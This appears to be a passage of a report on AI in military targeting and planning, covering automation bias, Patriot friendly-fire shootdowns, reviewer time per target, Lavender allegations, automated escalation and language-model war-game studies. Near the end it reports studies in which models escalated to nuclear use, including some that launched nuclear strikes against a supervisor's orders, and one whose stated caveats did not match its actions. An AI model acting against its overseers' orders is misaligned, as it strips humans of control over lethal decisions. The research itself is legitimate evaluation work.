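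The analysis used the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those where the AI advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as skill in the practice rounds.

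The opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. It can be just as deadly, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a child is beside the target. In the study, cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent for civilians.

Those last figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine random conditions included some form of AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with advice. The analysis counts 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then be counted as having rejected good advice.

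The study's results are encouraging for training, but they don't establish that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also not serving officers, and they did not take the test in combat. The researchers call for similar tests of sergeants and mid-career officers.

People may also distrust machines about some matters more than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, some participants agreed with a robot's advice but refused to credit its moral reasoning. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. This resembles Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour, in which machines predict and people judge. But a person's careful moral judgement about a vehicle offers little protection if the software has mislabelled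 it.

### Two shootdowns in 2003

The best-documented wartime cases of misplaced trust involve Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Patriot's radar detects an object and its computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The 2003 software followed rules programmers had written, so an engineer could in principle have explained any output, but Patriot crews could not do so in the time they had.

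At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

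The battery crew could not see how weak the evidence was. Programmers had made the criteria for an anti-radiation missile broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fit them. The Tornado did not identify itself because its transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, and because the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the battery crew lacked the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

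*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder and the rules themselves. The British account is more convincing, because a sound procedure should not allow one broken transponder to cause a missile launch.

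Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's later effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant.

In early April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, and it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

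The people who fired on the Tornado needed to know how little evidence supported one symbol. The battalion officer needed to predict what an order would make the system do. A warning that any ready launcher would fire by itself might have helped the officer do that, but an explanation of the false track would not have.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly hit every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so Patriot faced the problem of rare targets in an extreme form. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

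Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. For 12 years it trained officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and they lost skill at tracking everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The head of the Army's air defence branch complained afterwards of "unwarranted trust in automation", as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts.

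### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships and can also fire without a human command. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used their systems.

| | Army: Patriot in 2003 | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of working | Automatic engagement by default | People decide, and can switch on separate automatic functions |
| Identifying an aircraft | Mostly software | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
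| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the identification equipment may fail |

The Navy's approach makes it more likely that somebody will question a label, but it doesn't prevent disasters. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported that the plane was a military aircraft and was descending, although Aegis had correctly shown that it was civilian and climbing.

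*What is Human in Judgment?* says the crew in this incident rejected correct output, but Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters because sailors who misread a display under stress need a clearer one, while those who distrust it might learn to trust it.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the *Vincennes* and is not evidence of what the ship's crew had learned. Under its procedure, sailors get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew reached the same conclusion about the Tornado. Patriot also had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion. Training and doctrine probably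 affect which mistakes a crew is likely to make, but a handful of accidents is too few to establish how much.

After 2003, the Army added checks to the firing process and taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers left the job before they mastered it, and that similar errors occurred when tests departed from the script. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

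Taking away the automation can be dangerous too. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission first. No more ballistic missiles came after the restriction, so the coalition never found out what harm it would have done. Hawley thinks operators who insisted on checking everything would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

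### Putting uncertainty on the screen

In a monograph published by the US Army War College in August 2026, Pfaff argues that armed forces should judge people, software and data together, by how well the whole system fits the conditions it operates in. Pfaff proposes three kinds of measure: whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand (representational fit), whether it helps people form plausible explanations (inferential fit), and whether decisions improve with feedback (adaptive fit).

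Pfaff gives the example of armoured vehicles in a valley, too spread out for defence but too irregular for an attack. The software flags the pattern as unusual, and soldiers suggest it may be a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence arrives. The soldiers can still see the uncertainty because they are comparing explanations, whereas a Patriot crew saw one symbol.

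A screen for identifying launchers that follows this principle might list "launcher", "fuel lorry" and "decoy" as possibilities, with the date of each image and the observation that would best distinguish them. It would help most when staff had time to make that observation. The War College's proposal is a design framework, and someone still has to test whether officers who use such screens make fewer mistakes.

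In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference among the young civilians, so trained people may pay attention to stated reliability that others ignore. But the researchers had made both kinds of adviser right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" one was no better. If a system's stated confidence is as inflated as it was in the Air Force's experimental system, it may mislead officers who have learned to take such numbers seriously more than it misleads others.

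## Speed, volume and the time left for human review

An accurate display of uncertainty helps only an officer who has time to read it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. Staff who plan a bombing campaign usually have longer, but AI lets them find targets much faster, and someone has to decide how many of them to attack each day and how long to spend checking each one.

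### Boyd's loop

The usual argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a theorist. In his model, a pilot in a dogfight observes the other aircraft, orients himself by working out what its movement means, decides on a manoeuvre and acts. He then observes the enemy's response and starts again. A pilot who completes this loop faster than his opponent forces the opponent to keep reacting to a situation that has already changed.

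The same reasoning applies on the ground. Suppose a launcher crew needs 20 minutes to park, fire and drive away. A force that takes 30 minutes to find the launcher, approve a strike and carry it out will strike after the launcher has left, while one that takes 15 minutes will hit it. The crew will then practise until it can leave in ten minutes. Neither side can settle on a comfortable pace, because the speed it needs depends on its opponent.

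Even people who want tighter rules accept much of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, grants that the military case for them is serious if they let a force complete the loop before its adversary does. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper has said AI tools cut some processes in the Iran campaign from hours or days to seconds.

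But Boyd cared about more than speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, stresses that Boyd treated orientation as the most important step, because people's experience, culture and expectations shape what they notice and which choices they consider. If staff wrongly believe that a building is still a barracks, a faster loop just means they bomb it sooner. Critics whom Johnson cites think the model suits air combat but offers little help with insurgencies, civil wars or nuclear crises. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested theory.

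The loop also depends on feedback. A pilot sees at once whether a turn worked, but the planners of a bombing campaign may wait days for a reliable damage report. If a force strikes ten times before the first report arrives, it cannot use the results of the earlier strikes to adjust the later ones.

### How many minutes each target gets

Simple arithmetic limits how carefully people can check targets:

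minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes available) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Suppose a force wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has 20 reviewers on duty throughout. They have 28,800 minutes in total (20 × 1,440), or 28.8 minutes per target. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target separately, each review gets 9.6 minutes. The figure of 20 reviewers is invented because the Pentagon has not published how many people checked targets in any recent campaign.

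The true figure could be much higher, because staff prepare many targets long before a war. If they had already studied 800 of the 1,000 and needed only five minutes for each to confirm that nothing had changed, they would have 124 minutes for each of the other 200.

It could also be lower. Reviewers must examine the proposals they reject as well as those they approve. With the earlier detector, whose flags were right 31 per cent of the time, they would have to examine about 3,200 flags to find 1,000 real targets, which leaves nine minutes per flag. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 appear in one hour, the same 20 people have six minutes for each, however quiet the rest of the day is.

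Hiring more reviewers solves only part of the problem. Finding out who uses a building in the morning, at lunch and at night takes a day of watching, no matter how many analysts do it.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). He said the operation resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets. He also mentioned "hundreds" of preplanned targets but gave no first-day total for these, so the share of that day's targets that staff had prepared beforehand is unknown.

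US Central Command (CENTCOM) later published running totals of about 6,000 targets after 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026), more than 11,000 by 28 March and more than 13,000 by 6 April. The last column below applies these rounded figures to the hypothetical staff of 20, assuming one review per target.

| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
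| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 417 | 69 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 | 92 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 | 130 |

The pace fell by more than three quarters after the first day, so the figure of 1,000 a day is a poor guide to the whole campaign. The slower pace didn't necessarily make checking easier, because staff probably found more of the later targets during the war, and those needed more work than a well-documented factory.

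A count of targets may also understate the work, because planners normally choose an aim point for each bomb or missile. In the Iran Watch transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine says American forces delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in about two days. Many targets must have received several weapons.

It is harder to establish how much of this pace came from AI. Just Security repeats a report that 1,000 targets a day was ten times what the force could process before Maven. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's AI and data systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. An aircraft takes longer than a few seconds to reach its target, so the "seconds"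 figure can cover only part of the targeting cycle, and Stanley did not specify which part.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. It links to a Reuters story from 20 March, when the count was still below 11,000, so at least the total must come from another source. The commentary acknowledges that AI's involvement in a strike does not prove that AI chose the target.

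### Approval and control

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They probably spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The witness list included no Pentagon official who could have described how reviewers work.

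Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. He and the witnesses could both be right, because an officer can make the final decision on every strike and still have no good reason to refuse any of them. The Foreign Policy in Focus commentary lists three conditions that would put an officer in that position: seeing only the final recommendation, being unable to inspect the data behind it, and having seconds to decide.

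Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) observes that AI now plays a part in choosing targets, deciding what kind of force to use and judging how much weight to give the likely civilian harm. An officer with 9.6 minutes may have to consider all of these as well as whether the label is right.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that people and targeting software produce results together, so their mistakes should not be compared separately, as the software's defenders often do when they reply that people make more of them. An accurate detector can lead to worse strikes if it generates so many proposals that reviewers stop checking the outdated records behind them. The argument is sound, but it also means that a mediocre detector could lead to better strikes if it left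 reviewers more time.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, described a system of the same name that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune (2024), the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Those with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

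According to a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

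That check could catch only one kind of mistake. A reviewer might notice if a militant had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother, because the target would still be male. Officers reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were not militants. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and a thorough review would have rejected roughly one name in ten. If reviewers rejected far fewer, that would suggest they were approving whatever they saw.

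The length of the list did not by itself force officers to hurry. At 20 seconds per name, 20 reviewers could check 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. At 28.8 minutes per name, the same reviewers would need 37 days, working around the clock. The war lasted much longer than that, so the army could have spent half an hour on each name if it had been willing to wait or assign more staff. According to Fortune, the sources attributed the short reviews to both the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it. Officers apparently kept the checks short because they thought junior suspects were not worth more time, not because the software required it.

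Israel reportedly used two other systems alongside Lavender. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises +972's reporting on Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings instead of people and reportedly generates targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The other system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a person on Lavender's list returned home, often to their family. Such an alert limits the time to act, because the person may leave again. That limit doesn't explain a short identity check, since officers could have checked the name while waiting for the alert.

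The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it maintains that the computer-generated information is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. But it told The Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

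Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. +972's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of his own habits early in the war, so it isn't an average. The military's statement that people made the decisions could be true even if each review took 20 seconds. Logs of how long officers looked at each file, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence than either side's description.

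### When automated systems respond to each other

Speed creates a different danger when both sides automate. Suppose one country's air-defence software turns on its targeting radars whenever aircraft come too close, and its neighbour's software sends more aircraft whenever it detects those radars. Although both rules look defensive, together they can turn a stray patrol into a confrontation before anyone in either capital hears of it.

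Whether a confrontation between automated systems escalates depends on how strongly each system reacts. If each response takes two seconds and is 10 per cent larger than the action that provoked it, the confrontation grows to nearly 11 times its original size after 25 responses, or 50 seconds. If each response is 10 per cent smaller, the confrontation shrinks to about 7 per cent of its original size in the same time. In either case, a leader who needs five minutes to understand the situation and intervene would do so only after 150 responses.

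Neither country can rule out escalation by testing only its own software. If one side's responses are 0.9 times as large as the provocation and the other's are 1.2 times as large, each full exchange makes the confrontation 1.08 times as large. The first side's system would de-escalate against a copy of itself, but its confrontation with the other side's system would still grow.

The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and regained most of the loss the same day. American regulators traced the sharpest part of the fall to a large automated order to sell futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while few other buyers were left. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped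 trading for five seconds, and prices steadied.

In one respect, the analogy makes war look safer than it is. The futures exchange could halt all trading in the contracts at once, and the stock exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled thousands of share trades made at absurd prices. Enemies have no shared authority that can halt the fighting, and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

In other respects, the analogy with automated trading exaggerates the danger. A trading program can buy and sell in milliseconds, but aircraft take time to reach their targets and launchers run out of missiles. These limits give people a chance to intervene, provided that the software shows them what is happening. Most armed forces also require a person to approve attacks, which interrupts the chain of automated reactions unless that person approves everything. The analogy fits best where actions are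 electronic, as in jamming and cyber operations, or where both sides have put fast autonomous weapons close together.

Johnson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to explain why putting a supervisor beside each system may not be enough. Perrow studied systems that are complex, meaning that failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes another. Complexity favours letting people on the spot respond, while tight coupling favours central control. A radar operator can act quickly but sees only one part of the confrontation, and a leader who can see all of it may act too late.

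Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* warns of accidental conflict and mentions a US Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize. That accident involved only one system, so it is not evidence that two opposing systems would escalate. There is no well-documented case of a war that began through such escalation, but the risk is plausible enough for governments to discuss. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by a US government commission on AI, proposes discussing risks with competitors, along with rigorous testing and limits on specific applications. Such talks would help because each side has only half of the information needed to predict how their systems would interact.

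### When faster analysis leaves more time to think

Supporters of military AI argue that speed can improve deliberation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises the benefits they claim as better awareness of the situation, less mental burden and faster response. For example, if software finds a launcher sooner, the commander has more time to think before the launcher moves.

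Suppose a launcher will stay in place for 70 minutes. If analysts take an hour to find it, the commander has ten minutes to check the target. If software finds it in five minutes, the commander has 65 minutes, enough to send another drone and ask a lawyer about the house next door. But if the commander still spends only ten minutes checking because headquarters wants the next target, all 55 minutes saved are used to act sooner.

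The same trade-off applies to volume, where supporters have a better argument than critics usually admit. Cukor recalled that gathering data left people only 3 per cent of their time for analysis. At the old pace of roughly 100 targets a day, the hypothetical staff of 20 would have had 288 minutes per target but spent only about nine of them on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could strike 1,000 targets a day, ten times as many, and spend 28.8 minutes analysing each one, about three times as long as before.

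That result depends heavily on the 3 per cent figure. If analysts had spent half their time on analysis, they would have had 144 minutes for it before, and the tenfold increase would cut that by four fifths. When software takes over everything except checking, each target gets more checking time only if the number of targets grows by a factor of less than one divided by the share of time previously spent on checking. That limit is about 33-fold for a share of 3 per cent and twofold for 50 per cent. Even below the limit, a target may get less checking than before, because some of the gathering was itself a form of checking.

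Extra time also helps only if reviewers can use it to learn more and can act on what they find. An officer who looks at the same marked target on a screen for half an hour learns little more than one who looks for a minute, and automation bias may lead both to accept the system's identification. The officer needs access to the underlying records, another sensor to send, and permission to let a target go.

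Commanders can most easily use saved time this way against targets that don't move. Bombing a factory a day later usually makes little difference unless surprise matters, but a launcher left alone for ten more minutes may fire a missile that kills people. The first day's strikes in Iran were rushed partly to hit everything before the enemy could react, but staff could have checked many of those targets in the weeks before.

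The US Army's goal of a thousand good decisions an hour would leave the 18th Airborne Corps's 20-person targeting cell with 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, if everyone in the cell did nothing else.

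## Language models as advisers in planning and crises

An officer with 72 seconds has time to look again at a marked vehicle but not to read a plan for attacking it. Armed forces increasingly use language models to read such plans and do much of the writing. These programs learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. A model can condense forty patrol reports into a page, draft several ways to destroy a launcher, compare their risks, and answer a question about whether to attack at all.

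Most of the public evidence about such projects is American. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model to analyse adversaries and draft courses of action (alternative plans). Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Claude summarised intelligence on classified networks. Thunderforge, a project that Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft won in 2025, is supposed to draft plans and orders and then test them in automated war games.

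In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But they point out that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans.

### Why plans are harder to score than pictures

Plans are harder to judge than a detector's labels, which are either right or wrong. Only some parts of a plan have right answers, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel, and as Pfaff pointed out, even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good.

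Scoring a language model's advice is even harder because rephrasing the question or reordering the options can change the answer. The answer can also change when someone repeats the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random.

A language model's prose can hide uncertainty that a numerical score, such as a detector's 0.55, would show. The model can merge a clear satellite picture and an informant's guess into one smooth paragraph in which both seem equally reliable. Human analysts write such paragraphs too, but their commander can ask them what they actually saw.

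### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force avoided some of these difficulties by testing the parts of planning that experts can check. In 2025 it ran three trials in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of military staff. It said that in the first trial AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

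| Trial | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second: matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Third: courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% of plans workable for the best tool |

Some of the fast plans in the second trial would have failed. According to a general on the project, the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par" with that of people. Both accounts can be true if the people also made mistakes.

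Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised that share above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty, and an officer would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each.

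The third trial produced the most impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that staff from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven software teams on problems such as moving aircraft to new bases. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet for its software beforehand.

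The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best team, or an average tool with an average team, but Henley does not give scores for the other tools. He also does not specify how many of them used language models, so the result is evidence about planning software in general. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. This may have hidden the kind of mistake that the general reported from the second trial.

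Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If software did every step with 97 per cent reliability and nobody caught its errors, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

A trial in May 2026 joined three of the steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous results but that analysis was still under way. A further trial ended by early September. Its organisers said that their workload data were encouraging, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026),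 but the report includes no success rates.

### The case for a longer list of options

Ohlund's main argument for the tools is that they let a staff consider more possibilities. A bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, each of which carries different risks and needs different support from tankers, jammers and cyber units. Software can work out dozens of these approaches where people under pressure work out one or two, and the commander can keep several available as the situation develops.

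The argument for considering a longer list of options is strong because experienced officers often adopt the first workable plan that resembles something they have seen before. If a launcher is parked near a clinic, for example, a longer list might include jamming its communications or waiting until it drives away. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at the start of the third trial, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "80% solutions" that people could build on. Staff who use drafts in this way keep much of their own judgement and are less affected by the software's mistakes.

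But 300 plans could all be versions of the same air strike. The published results cover how many options the tools produced and how many would work, but not how much the options differed or whether commanders made better choices. No general will read 300 plans, so the list has to be cut to a handful. Ohlund wants computers to prepare the "highest quality menu of decisions", but if the software ranks jamming eleventh, the commander may never learn that it was an option. The commander can therefore end up with fewer real choices even when the staff has more options.

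### Unlawful targets in a simulated air war

A workable military plan can still be a crime. Drinkall tested whether language models would choose such plans in a simulated 14-turn air war involving six imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model. Each nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of air strike. Five of these hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Unlike most planning tests, the benchmark therefore includes answers that are clearly wrong.

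Each model played 30 simulations, 90 in all.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random choice would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets, and even Llama made fewer than half that many. But armed forces hold targeting staff to a much higher standard than random choice, and would dismiss a planner who proposed bombing a refugee camp once a month.

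Drinkall also gave every dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since each kind of target had a fixed toll, the models must have moved towards deadlier kinds as the war went on. A test with only one decision at the start would have missed this shift.

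Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the available actions were strikes, and that the experiment had no human players for comparison. The models are also old now, and none was adapted for military use. An officer in a real headquarters would probably notice a proposal to bomb a hospital, so the strikes on dual-use targets are more worrying. They were far more common, the models chose them at similar rates, and a lawyer would have to weigh the civilian harm from each against its military advantage.

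### Simulated nuclear crises

Drinkall adapted the method from Rivera and colleagues, who in 2024 put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those experiments started the present debate but are a poor guide to current models.

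Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test at King's College London. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the other's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure or a disobedient unit. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

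| Share of appearances in which a model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the simulated accidents, although it had already chosen to issue a final nuclear warning in one game and to expand its nuclear campaign in the other.

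Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline but only one of the six without. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven, but Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Its opponents' forecasts were badly wrong because they had seen many turns of restraint and predicted more, much as CIA analysts in 1962 reasoned from what the Soviet Union had never done before.

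A model's written reasoning can be reassuring even when its recommendation is dangerous. In one game, Claude wrote in its self-assessment, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled". Advisers usually gain credibility when they state the right caveat, but Claude's caveat had no visible effect on its advice.

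Payne describes the models as having distinct strategic personalities and calls Gemini "The Madman". Some of that personality came from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Several of Gemini's passages celebrating its own unpredictability come from games in which it played that leader. The rules may also have discouraged compromise, since every game ended with a winner.

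### Asking whether to go to war

Other researchers have asked models for one decision at a time, which makes it easier to see what changes the answer. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. They put real countries in the leading role and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

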